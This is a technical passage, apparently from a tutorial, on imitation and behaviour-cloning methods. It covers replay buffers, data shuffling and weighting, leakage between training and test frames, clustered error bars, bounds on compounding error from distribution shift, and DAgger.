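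Pomerleau expected trouble on long straight roads, where the network would see many similar images, forget what it had learned about bends and learn always to steer straight ahead. He describes this as a potential problem and does not report a run in which it happened. (He also expected trouble from drivers who never leave the centre of the road, which is a matter of the state distribution.)

His remedy was a buffer of 200 road images. In each cycle, software shifted the newest image sideways by various amounts to make 14 more, and adjusted the steering direction for each to match. These 15 images replaced 15 old ones, and the network made one training pass over all 200. The network could drive after about 50 cycles, or about five minutes.

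A cycle took about six seconds. With purely random replacement, each old image would have had a 92.5% chance of surviving a cycle, and only about 21% of the earlier images would have been left after two minutes of straight road. Pomerleau instead discarded the ten images with the lowest error, which kept familiar straight stretches from filling the buffer, and five others at random. Without the random discards, mislabeled images from the driver's momentary mistakes would have accumulated, because the network could never learn to fit them.

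Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives a different rule, in which each new image replaces an old one with a similar steering direction. This preserves the mix of directions in the buffer. Both rules change which examples are in the training set as well as their order. On a long straight road, they keep more bends in the set than the driver's recent frames would contain.

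### Experience replay and live ratings

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) coined the term *experience replay* for storing past experiences and presenting them to the learning algorithm again. He wanted to avoid wasting experience, since some experiences are rare and others, such as collisions, cause damage. He replayed sequences backwards, from the outcome to the actions that led to it, so that credit or blame would reach the earlier actions faster, but this order still keeps neighbouring frames together.

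Mnih and colleagues used random replay, storing the latest million frames of play and training on random batches of 32. They argued that random selection reduces the variance of the updates by breaking the correlation between successive samples. It also mixes data from many earlier versions of the policy, which makes feedback loops less likely when the policy's choices determine its next examples.

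*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied replay to live human ratings. A person watched a program play the Atari game Bowling and rated its behaviour as it played. A network learned to predict the rating for each state and action, and the program chose the action with the highest predicted rating. Ratings arrived about once every 25 frames, so the program trained on each new rating immediately and on stored ratings from a replay buffer every 10 frames. Warnell and colleagues added the buffer because feedback was sparse, and they state that its purpose was not to overcome instability.

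Each rating applied to everything the program had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 frames per second, each rating gives roughly 76 frames the same label. A 15-minute session with 1,000 ratings therefore produces about 76,000 labelled rows, and the average frame gets about four ratings. Replaying the rows lets the network fit the ratings faster but adds no new human judgements.

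After about seven minutes, the agents' average score passed that of the nine people training them. The older TAMER method had no replay buffer and did not learn a useful policy in 15 minutes. It also used a linear model and a different loss, so the comparison does not show how much replay contributed. Lin noted that replay helps only if the laws governing the environment do not change quickly, and the same limit applies to ratings. If a person becomes stricter as the program improves, the old ratings reflect a standard that the person no longer holds.

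### What shuffling changes

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) states that random replay re-establishes the i.i.d. setting. This is true only in the sense that rows drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed table are independent given the table. They are still dependent as draws from the population that produced the table, because they all come from the same few drives.

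The remaining dependence has a simple formula. The covariance of two random draws equals the variance of the table's average, because the table is all that the draws have in common. That variance is σ² divided by the effective sample size, so the correlation between two draws is

1 / (effective sample size).

In the shade example, where the vehicle passes in and out of tree shade and the 20 drives are equivalent to 256 independent frames, two random draws have correlation 1/256. This correlation is small enough to ignore within a batch, but the variance of an average over draws never falls below σ²/256, no matter how many draws it includes.

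Drawing a single batch of 32 frames at random from all the drives, instead of taking successive frames from one drive, makes the variance of its average loss about 18 times smaller. With successive frames the variance is 0.62σ², equivalent to averaging about 1.6 independent frames. With random draws it is 0.035σ², equivalent to averaging about 29.

Shuffling solves an optimisation problem by decorrelating the batches, which makes each gradient a better estimate of the gradient over the whole table. It does not change the rows, so the average loss over the table and the policy that minimises it stay the same. The effective sample size is still 256, the frames still come from the expert's state distribution, and a table of corrections still contains only the moments when people chose to correct. If a program computed the gradient over all 10,000 rows before every update, the order of the rows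 would not affect training.

Most programs shuffle the table, go through every row once, and then reshuffle, rather than drawing rows with replacement. Drawing 10,000 times with replacement from a table of 10,000 rows would miss about 37% of them. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that reshuffling often converges faster or reaches a better result, and that it is preferred in large codebases.

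Robot learning also uses shuffling. The training example in *LeRobot* (2026), an open-source library, sets its data loader to shuffle. The library can also stream frames without first downloading the dataset. A program that reads a stream in order can shuffle only the frames it holds in memory, so those frames need to come from many trajectories. In language-model fine-tuning, a trajectory may be a conversation, made up of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of frames. The model usually processes all the tokens of a conversation in one update, so shuffling changes the order of conversations but not the order of tokens within them.

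### Weighting by frame or by trajectory

A shuffled table gives each frame the same weight, so a trajectory of 900 frames counts three times as much as one of 300. The alternative is to average within each trajectory first. With m trajectories, of which the i-th has T_i frames, the two objectives are

by frame: Σ_i Σ_t L(s_it) / Σ_i T_i

by trajectory: (1/m) Σ_i [(1/T_i) Σ_t L(s_it)].

The choice between weighting frames equally and weighting trajectories equally changed a reported loss from 0.17 to 0.3 earlier, and during training it can change the policy. Suppose ten people drive a course at 10 km/h and record 900 frames each, while ten others drive it at 30 km/h and record 300 frames each. A policy learns to predict the speed from the camera image with a squared loss, and nothing in the image reveals who is driving. The best prediction is 20 km/h if trajectories are weighted equally, but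 15 km/h if frames are, because slow drivers leave more frames at every point on the course.

When all the demonstrators follow one policy, weighting every frame equally is well justified because the log-probability of their actions is a sum over frames, so maximizing it is maximum likelihood. If the model can also represent that policy, weighting by frame and weighting by trajectory both recover it given enough data, and weighting by frame usually needs less data. The two weightings lead to different policies when demonstrators differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture, or when the model is too simple to fit every state. Weighting by trajectory then makes sense if each person or each run should count equally.

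Developers can weight trajectories equally by giving each frame the weight 1/T_i, where T_i is the number of frames in its trajectory, or by picking a trajectory at random and then a frame within it. *RESETTLE* (2026), on robots that recover from their own failures, describes a loader that takes a short clip from each selected episode (a single run of a task). This also weights trajectories equally if every episode is equally likely to be selected. For language models, averaging over all tokens gives a 2,000-token answer 20 times the weight of a 100-token answer.

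Small details of a data loader can also change the weights. In *Rewiring Semantics, Dynamics, and Control* (2026), a robot model learns to predict future frames. Near the end of an episode, the loader replaces the missing future frames with copies of the last frame, and these copies count toward the loss. The paper uses data from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with 273,465 frames in 1,693 episodes, or about 162 per episode. If a model had to predict each of the next eight frames, an episode of that length would have 36 copies among its targets, or nearly 3%. In a 40-frame episode, the share would be about 11%.

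### Leakage between training and test frames

Holding out random frames does not work for testing a policy on trajectory data, because almost every held-out frame is next to a training frame. If a random 80% of the frames are used for training, the chance that neither neighbour of a held-out frame is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 96% of held-out frames have at least one neighbour in the training set. If the rows are overlapping windows of five frames, 96% of held-out windows share four of their five frames with a training window.

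Information from the test frames has then *leaked* into training. Suppose the driver turns the headlights on in shade and off in sun, and every image shows the date and time in one corner. A model could copy the label of the training frame with the nearest time, without using the light in the image. In the shade example, a frame k frames away has the same label with probability ½(1 + 0.95^k), and the nearest training frame is k frames away with probability 0.96 × 0.04^(k−1), so the model's expected accuracy under a random frame split is 97.4%. On a new drive, the nearest training frame comes from a different drive, and the accuracy is 50%.

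Few models are that useless, but a network can recognise a drive from a smear on the lens or the shape of the clouds. In the example of the knocked camera mount, each drive has its own steering offset, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across drives, and each frame adds noise of the same size. A network that learns each drive's offset has a mean squared error of about 0.01 on held-out frames from those drives, but at least 0.02 on new drives. The random split also favours the model that best memorises the drives, so developers who use it to compare models may choose the wrong one.

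Carreira and colleagues point out that a model labeling objects in a video may learn to label everything red as "chair" if a chair is the only red thing in the room. This works for the rest of the recording but fails in the next room. They therefore score each model both on the stream it is learning from and on a separate stream it does not learn from.

For one published configuration, Han and colleagues report an error in predicting future frames of 0.059 on the training stream and 0.073 on a separate stream, which is 24% higher. When they reran the configuration, the separate stream had the lower error, at 0.026 against 0.032. One stream may simply be harder to predict than the other. The training stream also has less of an advantage here than test frames would have in a random frame split, because the model predicts each stretch of the stream before learning from it.

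### Splitting by whole groups

The remedy is to keep everything that shares a source on the same side of the split.

1. Record the drive, driver, course and recording session for each frame.
2. Decide what will be new when the policy is in use. If it will make new drives on a familiar course, hold out whole drives. If it will meet new courses, hold out whole courses.
3. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and test sets. Do this before cutting drives into windows or making altered copies of images, so that all 15 versions of one of ALVINN's images, for instance, land on the same side.
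4. Compute everything that depends on the data, such as the average brightness used to normalise images, from the training groups only.
5. Choose settings on the validation groups, and use the test groups once, at the end.

RESETTLE splits its LIBERO demonstrations this way, with 90% of the episodes for training and 10% for validation. This prevents leakage between frames of the same episode. But a random split by episode normally leaves most tasks in both sets, so the validation score measures performance on new episodes of familiar tasks.

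Groups can overlap, as when four people each drive once on each of five courses, making 20 drives. Holding out one person leaves 15 drives for training, but all five courses appear in both the training and test sets. To test a new person on a new course, the developer must train on the 12 drives by the other three people on the other four courses, test on a single drive and leave out the remaining seven. One drive is a poor test, so the developer would repeat this for all 20 combinations of person and course. The 20 results still would not be independent, because their training sets would overlap heavily.

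If there is only one long recording, a developer can test on its final part and leave a gap between that part and the training data. In the shade example, a gap of 100 frames reduces the correlation across it to 0.006. A gap doesn't help with anything that stays constant throughout the recording, such as the driver or the camera mount.

### Error bars from whole trajectories

The same grouping gives a valid error bar without an estimate of how quickly correlation fades. If all drives have the same length, the policy's average loss on each of the m drives can be treated as one data point. The standard error of the overall average is then s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the m averages. This *clustered* standard error allows for any pattern of dependence within a drive and requires only that the drives be independent of each other.

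Suppose the policy from earlier, which steers wrongly in every frame when the sun is low, was chosen before anyone looked at these 20 drives. If the sun was low in nine of them, the estimated error rate is 0.45, while the true rate is 0.5.

A bootstrap gives nearly the same answer by simulation. We draw 20 drives at random with replacement from the original 20, keep all the frames of each drawn drive, and compute the error rate. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of these error rates. Drawing individual frames instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

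| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 frames treated as independent | 0.005 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Clustered by drive | 0.114 | 0.21 to 0.69 |
| Bootstrap over whole drives | 0.111 | 0.25 to 0.65 |

Only the first interval misses the true rate. The clustered interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual 1.96, because s is estimated from only 20 numbers.

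If the drives differ in length, the frame-weighted average A is a ratio of two sums, and both vary from sample to sample. Let S_i be the total loss on drive i and let e_i = S_i − A·T_i, the amount by which that total exceeds what an average drive of the same length would have. The clustered standard error is then

√[ m/(m − 1) × Σ_i e_i² ] / Σ_i T_i.

In the earlier example, half the runs ended early in a ditch. With ten runs of each kind, the frame-weighted average of 0.17 would have a standard error of 0.025, and the trajectory-weighted average of 0.3 would have a standard error of 0.046. The smaller error bar is no reason to prefer the frame-weighted average, because the two averages measure different things.

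These error bars describe a fixed policy. To measure how much the policy depends on which drives happened to be recorded, the developer has to retrain it on each bootstrap sample. If a drive appears more than once in a sample, all its copies must stay on the same side of any further split, or data will leak across the split again.

### When there are too few groups

Both methods estimate variation between groups, so they need enough groups. Holding out 20% of the 20 drives leaves four for testing. If each drive has an even chance of low sun, all four will have the same light one time in eight. The policy then has the same loss on all 2,000 test frames, and both methods give a standard error of zero.

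Even when the four drives differ, the bootstrap standard error is too small on average. It corresponds to dividing by m rather than m − 1 in the formula for s², which makes it 13% smaller than the clustered standard error when m is 4 and 3% smaller when m is 20. Four drives also give only 35 different bootstrap samples, and no bootstrap average can lie outside the range of the four original averages. The clustered interval can allow for the small number of drives by extending 3.18 standard errors on each side, but that multiplier assumes that the drive averages are roughly normally distributed, and averages that are all either zero or one are far from normal.

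Unequal trajectory lengths reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose one drive has 9,500 frames and 19 others have 500 each. If the loss is constant within each drive, the frame-weighted average is only as precise as an average over (Σ_i T_i)² / Σ_i T_i² = 3.8 drives of equal length, where T_i is the number of frames in drive i. Using 20 as the sample size would greatly overstate the precision.

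Error bars should reflect the number of *independent* groups. If four people recorded the 20 drives and their driving styles affect the loss, an error bar meant to cover other drivers is based on only four groups, and more drives by the same people would not increase that number. Similarly, drives recorded on a single afternoon can't show how much the loss varies from one afternoon to another. With so few groups, it is better to report the average for each group than an error bar, and to use any further recording time on new people and new days.

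## Why errors grow when the learner's actions choose its next states

With thousands of independent drives and a careful split, a developer could measure a policy's loss on the expert's states almost exactly. But when the policy drives alone, it may reach other states. *Learner-caused distribution shift* is the difference between d(expert), the distribution of states in the training data, and d(learner), the distribution of states the trained policy reaches when it chooses the actions. Many papers call this covariate shift, though that term covers any change in the distribution of a model's inputs.

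The distribution shift is separate from the correlation between frames. One random frame from each of a million drives would form an i.i.d. dataset, but a policy trained on it would still drive through states drawn from d(learner). A policy that matched the expert perfectly would cause no shift, but the frames within each of its drives would be as correlated as the expert's.

The shift occurs only if the policy still makes some imitation errors. A policy that agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits never leaves those states, so if unlimited demonstrations removed every such error, they would remove the shift too. In practice some error remains, and the theory concerns how much a small error rate on the expert's states can worsen performance once the policy chooses the actions.

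### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t. The average of ε_t over the T steps is ε, the policy's error rate on d(expert). The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, which is the classic bound.

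In the proof, the expert and the policy drive identical vehicles from the same start, through the same gusts of wind and over the same patches of ice.

1. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, both vehicles are in the same state. A first disagreement at step t therefore requires the policy to disagree in the expert's own state at step t, which has probability ε_t.
2. The probability of any disagreement during the run is at most ε_1 + … + ε_T = Tε.
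3. After a disagreement the policy may be in states that the data never covered, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every step. This adds at most T.
4. The expected excess cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

Ross and colleagues quote this bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010) and point out that some problems reach it. This happens, for example, if the policy makes mistakes only in the first frame, with probability Tε, and a mistake there puts the vehicle in a ditch for the rest of the run. The average error rate is ε, and if the expert's cost is zero, the expected excess cost is exactly T²ε. In drives of 500 frames, an error rate of 0.0002 then means that one run in ten starts in the ditch and that the vehicle spends an average of 50 frames per run there. If states did not depend on earlier actions, the same error rate would give an average of 0.1 mistakes per run.

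The bound is often too loose to be informative. The excess cost cannot exceed T, so for a 500-frame drive (T = 500) the bound adds no information once ε reaches 1/500.

### Kääriäinen's sequence

Even a reversible mistake can add a lot to the total error. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a learner predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. The learner is given the correct previous output during training but has to use its own prediction at test time.

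One process that gives his formula is a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The learner knows the rule but slips with probability ε at each step. A slip puts it out of phase, and every later output is wrong until another slip puts it back. The output at step t is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]. Adding this up over T steps gives

expected mistakes = T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + ½.

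For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 50 − 45.77 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes. If every input were the correct previous output, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average. With T = 500, it would make 92 mistakes when using its own outputs and 0.5 when given the correct ones. While Tε is small, the expected number of mistakes is roughly T²ε/2, so doubling the length of the sequence roughly quadruples it. In very long sequences, the expected share of wrong outputs approaches half.

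The learner in this example errs at the same rate however far it has gone wrong. An appendix to *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) instead models a robot whose errors each take it further from its training data and raise its error rate by a fixed amount k, until it errs at every step. If the rate starts at 0.001 and k is 0.1, the first error takes 1,000 steps on average, and the next nine together take about 28. The fixed increase is an assumption of the model and was not measured.

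*Where to Look* (2026) tested a model that moves towards a target viewpoint. The model chose the expert's action in 72.1% of recorded states but succeeded in only 9.4% of its own episodes, which last roughly 30 decisions. The paper attributes this gap to compounding error and to training that never covered recovery. The two figures alone can't establish that, because a model that errs in 28% of decisions would make about eight mistakes per episode even if its error rate never rose. Measuring how often the model chose the expert's action in states it reached itself would show how much distribution shift contributed.

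### Treating each trajectory as one example

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats each whole trajectory as one i.i.d. example and obtains a much better guarantee for behaviour cloning than the quadratic bound. Researchers had commonly taken that bound to mean that behaviour cloning needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer.

The simplest case has a short proof. Suppose a learner has m independent demonstrations and chooses among B deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks any policy that is *consistent* with the demonstrations, meaning the policy agrees with the expert in every recorded frame. For each policy, let p be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during a new drive by the expert.

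1. A policy agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm).
2. If p is greater than log(B/δ)/m, this probability is less than δ/B.
3. There are at most B such policies, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the demonstrations is less than δ.
4. With confidence 1 − δ, every consistent policy therefore has p ≤ log(B/δ)/m.

This p is the same for the policy's own drives as for the expert's. In the picture of the two identical vehicles, the first disagreement comes at the same moment on both, so the policy departs from the expert's choices somewhere on its own drive exactly when it disagrees somewhere on the expert's drive. Foster and colleagues describe this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step, because it replaces d(expert) with d(learner) without an extra factor of T. A departure adds at most T to the cost, so the expected excess cost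 is at most T log(B/δ)/m.

With a million policies and δ = 0.05, log(B/δ) is about 16.8. Twenty drives then guarantee that p is below 0.84, which is nearly useless. Two thousand drives guarantee that p is below 0.0084, whether each drive lasts 500 frames or 5,000. For 500-frame drives, that limits the expected excess cost to about 4.2.

One algorithm in Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) starts from the same set of consistent policies. Foster and colleagues' theorem also covers policies that output probabilities, with somewhat larger constants, and they prove a weaker version for experts whose actions are noisy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they varied the task's length and scaled the rewards so that length alone would not change the total reward. The learned policy's shortfall from the expert did not grow with length.

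### How both bounds can be right

The two proofs use different measures of error. A drive with any wrong frame has between 1 and T of them, so the per-frame error rate ε lies between p/T and p. Equivalently,

ε ≤ p ≤ Tε.

In the older argument, the m demonstrations bound ε by about log(B/δ)/m. Multiplying by T gives a bound on p, and multiplying by T again gives a bound on the cost. Foster and colleagues note that each multiplication can be tight. However, they can't both be tight for the same policy, as two policies for 500-frame drives illustrate.

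| Policy | Error rate per frame, ε | Probability of departing in a run, p |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in every frame of one drive in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong in a single frame of every drive | 0.002 | 1 |

A policy that is wrong throughout one drive in 100 can easily agree with dozens of demonstrations, but multiplying its ε by 500 greatly overstates p. If a policy is instead wrong once in every drive, multiplying by 500 gives p exactly, but a single demonstration is enough to rule the policy out. The new proof bounds p directly, without summing over steps.

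Kääriäinen's calculation still holds, because it takes the error rate as given, regardless of how many demonstrations the learner had. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner makes at least one mistake in 9.5% of sequences, and those sequences contain about 50 mistakes each. A deterministic policy with p = 0.095 would agree with all of 100 demonstrations with probability of only about 0.00005, so a learner with that much data, and with the expert in its class, would almost certainly have rejected it.

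Length can still matter because a longer run can accumulate more loss and a longer task may need a larger class of policies. If the learner chooses a separate policy for each step from b candidates, then B = b^T and log B = T log b. The table gives the resulting bounds, leaving out constants and δ.

| Cost | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run succeeds or fails | log B / m | T log b / m |
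| Up to 1 at every step | T log B / m | T² log b / m |

Growth becomes quadratic again only when penalties accumulate at every step and the steps share no parameters. Foster and colleagues observe that almost all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

### When no available policy matches the expert

The short proof holds only if at least one policy in the learner's class agrees with the expert everywhere, which is unlikely when the expert is human. A driver remembers the last road sign and hears the engine, while the policy's input may be only the current image. The class of policies is then *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain the expert's policy, so every policy the learner can choose is wrong somewhere.

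Selecting a policy by its per-frame loss can give a bad result. If the two policies in the first table were the only candidates, the learner would choose the one with an error rate of 0.002 over the one with 0.01, even though the chosen policy departs from the expert in every run and the other does so in one run in 100. In general, minimising ε can return a policy whose p is up to T times the smallest available. It can't be larger than that because the chosen policy's p is at most T times its ε, its ε is no larger than that of the policy with the smallest p, and that policy's ε is no larger than its p.

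Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove a related result for log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories, which also appeared in the analysis of effective sample sizes. Even if the class contains a policy within squared distance g of the expert, minimising log loss can return one at a squared distance of order Tg. The same factor of order T can arise with any objective that sums a loss over the steps, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

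The data contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator comparing policies on whole trajectories loses only a constant factor, but it is impractical to compute. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor for a simple class of sequence models. If the sequences contain only two symbols, efficient algorithms can reduce the factor from about T to about T/K for any fixed K.

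Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for such growth in simulated walking robots. The expert saw the simulator's full state, while the learner saw only the last three observations and so generally could not copy the expert exactly. They varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The shortfall of behaviour cloning grew strongly with task length, while that of DAgger, which trains on states the learner visits, grew less.

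Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of the growth than a shortage of demonstrations. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares experiments from two papers with different tasks and set-ups. Training the same learner once with the full state and once with partial observations would be a cleaner test.

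### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a continuous number, so a fitted policy differs at least slightly from the expert in nearly every frame. That makes p effectively 1, and the trajectory argument then gives no guarantee. Developers can still measure the size of each disagreement, but its effect depends on whether small deviations die out or grow.

Suppose each frame multiplies the vehicle's distance from its intended line by a, and imprecise steering adds a small error e. If a is 0.95, the distance never exceeds 20e. If a is 1.05, it reaches about 2,600e after 100 frames. The value of a depends partly on how the policy steers when the vehicle is off the line, and the recordings contain little information about how to steer there if the expert rarely leaves the line.

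Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even when disturbances die out exponentially, both without any control and under the expert's control. In the problems they construct, for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the learned policy's error when it acts can be larger than the achievable error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T.

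In this construction, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to show which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. The result applies to every method that uses only demonstrations, including those more elaborate than behaviour cloning. If the system itself may be unstable, exponential error growth can be unavoidable for every kind of policy.

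These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid them. Plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out. Policies that choose several actions at once, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also avoid it in the examples constructed for stable systems. In a simulation of one such system, behaviour cloning with a squared loss drifted badly, while a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. The simulated walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with task length.

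Another approach is to make the actions discrete. Many robot models round each action to one of a finite set of values and predict that value as a language model predicts a token. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the effect of this rounding need not grow exponentially. For noisy experts, their bound on the excess cost has one term that shrinks with more demonstrations and another of order T² times the rounding error. The bound requires a stable system and policies whose action probabilities change smoothly from state to state. Cao and Xie also prove that a cost of order T times the rounding error can remain however many demonstrations there are.

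The rounding method matters too. Dividing the range of steering angles into equal bins changes the action by at most a fixed amount in every state, whereas a learned code may keep the rounding error small only on average over the expert's states. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which such a code has a tiny average error on the expert's states, but the rounded expert loses a constant amount per step when it acts. They assume unlimited data, so the loss comes not from statistical error but from the rounding alone, which moves the system into states where the code works badly.

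### What log loss measures

The choice of loss matters for networks that output probabilities and never quite reach zero loss. It makes little difference for a finite set of deterministic policies, because a consistent policy has zero loss by any sensible measure.

Suppose a network samples its actions and gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 in each of the 500 frames of a drive. The probability that it matches the expert throughout is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A squared loss of (1 − 0.99)² per frame adds up to 0.05 over the drive, which looks small. The log loss, −log 0.99 per frame, adds up to about 5.03, and e^(−5.03) equals the probability of matching the expert throughout.

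For a deterministic expert, if the log loss over one drive adds up to L, the policy matches the whole drive with probability e^(−L). Since 1 − e^(−L) is never more than L, the departure probability p is at most the average of L over drives. Log loss therefore measures whole trajectories, even though training computes it one frame at a time. But a policy that gives zero probability to a single recorded action has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss can fail completely for this reason under misspecification.

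Held-out log loss can therefore guarantee good behaviour in use only when it is very low. To guarantee that at most 1% of 500-frame runs depart from the expert, the average loss must be at most 0.00002 per frame. Human demonstrators are rarely predictable enough for a learner to reach that level. At higher losses, whether held-out loss predicts success can only be determined by experiment.

### Validation loss and success in rollouts

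A policy with low validation loss may still perform poorly when it acts. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two driving models with the same prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy for a simulated task called Square succeeded in 80.7% of its rollouts (runs of the learned policy), while the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On the Transport task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Using a larger validation set did not lead to better policy selection, which suggests that noise in the measured loss was not the problem.

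Experiments with newer models show similar failures. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a robot arm to move a chess king between two named squares. They started from π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, and tested each trained version in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but no model succeeded at that point. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, while the success rate had risen to 10%.

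The error of the model's actions fell steadily during training, but it did not distinguish models that succeeded often from those that rarely did. After about 79,000 updates, the error was 22 to 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. Kripner and Straka measured these errors before a final phase in which the learning rate falls to zero, and they measured success after it. That phase could raise success by up to 31 percentage points, so the two measurements do not describe exactly the same models. But all five models went through the phase, so it alone does not explain why their success rates differed so much.

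Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether error on held-out demonstrations predicts success on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the error of 82 policies on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared those errors with the results of 930 rollouts. Within each kind, policies with lower error tended to succeed more. However, error and success both improve with more demonstrations, and the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better.

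Across kinds of policy, those with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 at 200 demonstrations. This correlation comes from only five model lines, whose errors cover different lengths of predicted movement. The fairest comparison is between π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model, because Cowling scored both over the same length. Their errors were almost equal, at 5.11 and 4.98, but π0.5 succeeded in 73% of rollouts and SmolVLA in 38%.

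Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its rest pose. When the arm moved, the success rates were 73% and 71%, and SmolVLA's held-out error predicted its success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Another method, Diffusion Policy, had the lowest held-out error in the study when trained on the full recordings, but failed to start in 96% of rollouts.

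The recordings begin with an idle period before the demonstrator moves, which can make per-frame error misleading. As a simplified example, suppose a 500-frame demonstration begins with 29 idle frames, the expert starts moving in the thirtieth, and the policy receives only the current image. A policy that always stays at rest in that position never starts moving, yet it is wrong in only one frame, an error rate of 0.002. A policy that moves at once is wrong in 29 frames, which gives it a higher error rate of 0.058.

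In this example, the rest pose makes up 6% of the demonstration and 100% of the failed rollout, so the shift is entirely in how often the state occurs. When Cowling removed the idle frames from the training data, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The validation scores looked slightly worse, though the two held-out sets contain different frames. The idle frames were probably not the only reason policies failed to start, because the retrained ones still did in 9% of rollouts.

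Some of the mismatch comes from the loss itself, not from distribution shift. The loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted demonstrations, not how accurate its final actions are. During training, their held-out loss rose two- to fivefold while the error of their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Developers should at least measure the error of the actions directly.

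That error is sometimes a useful guide within one training run. In *CogWAM* (2026), a paper on another robot model, the error tracked the robot's performance from one checkpoint to the next, but it did not explain the differences between tasks, where success ranged from 20 out of 20 to 5 out of 20 at the same checkpoint. The paper points out that comparing one predicted movement with one recorded movement can't show whether the robot will correct a mistake at its next decision or fail to grasp the object.

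Codevilla and colleagues found that choosing better validation data and metrics significantly improved the correlation between validation results and driving quality. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a new metric for the same purpose. But measuring a policy's error in states that no demonstration contains requires running the policy and finding out what the expert would have done there.

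## Asking for labels on the states the learner visits

The expert's answers about what to do in the states a policy reaches can serve as training data as well as a test of the policy. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, trains on these answers.

1. Record some demonstrations and fit a policy to them.
2. Let the newest policy drive, and record the states it visits.
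3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier ones, and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and return the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert labels the states after the run, too late to affect it, so the states are drawn from the state distribution of the policy that chose the actions.

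Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods with the same aim. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step, one after another, so a 500-frame drive needs 500 policies. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert making every decision and gradually hands them over to a random mixture of learned policies. With the setting Ross and colleagues used in their experiments, the expert would still make 12% of the decisions after 20 rounds. The final policy leaves out the expert and, at every step, picks at random from all the learned policies, including the poor early ones.

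DAgger can also let the expert make some decisions in the early rounds, each with probability β. This stops a poor first policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never reach. But in a run of T steps, the probability that the expert makes at least one decision is at most Tβ, so the states are close to the learner's own only if β is well below 1/T. The guarantee for DAgger therefore requires β to fall towards zero over the rounds.

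### From low regret to a good policy

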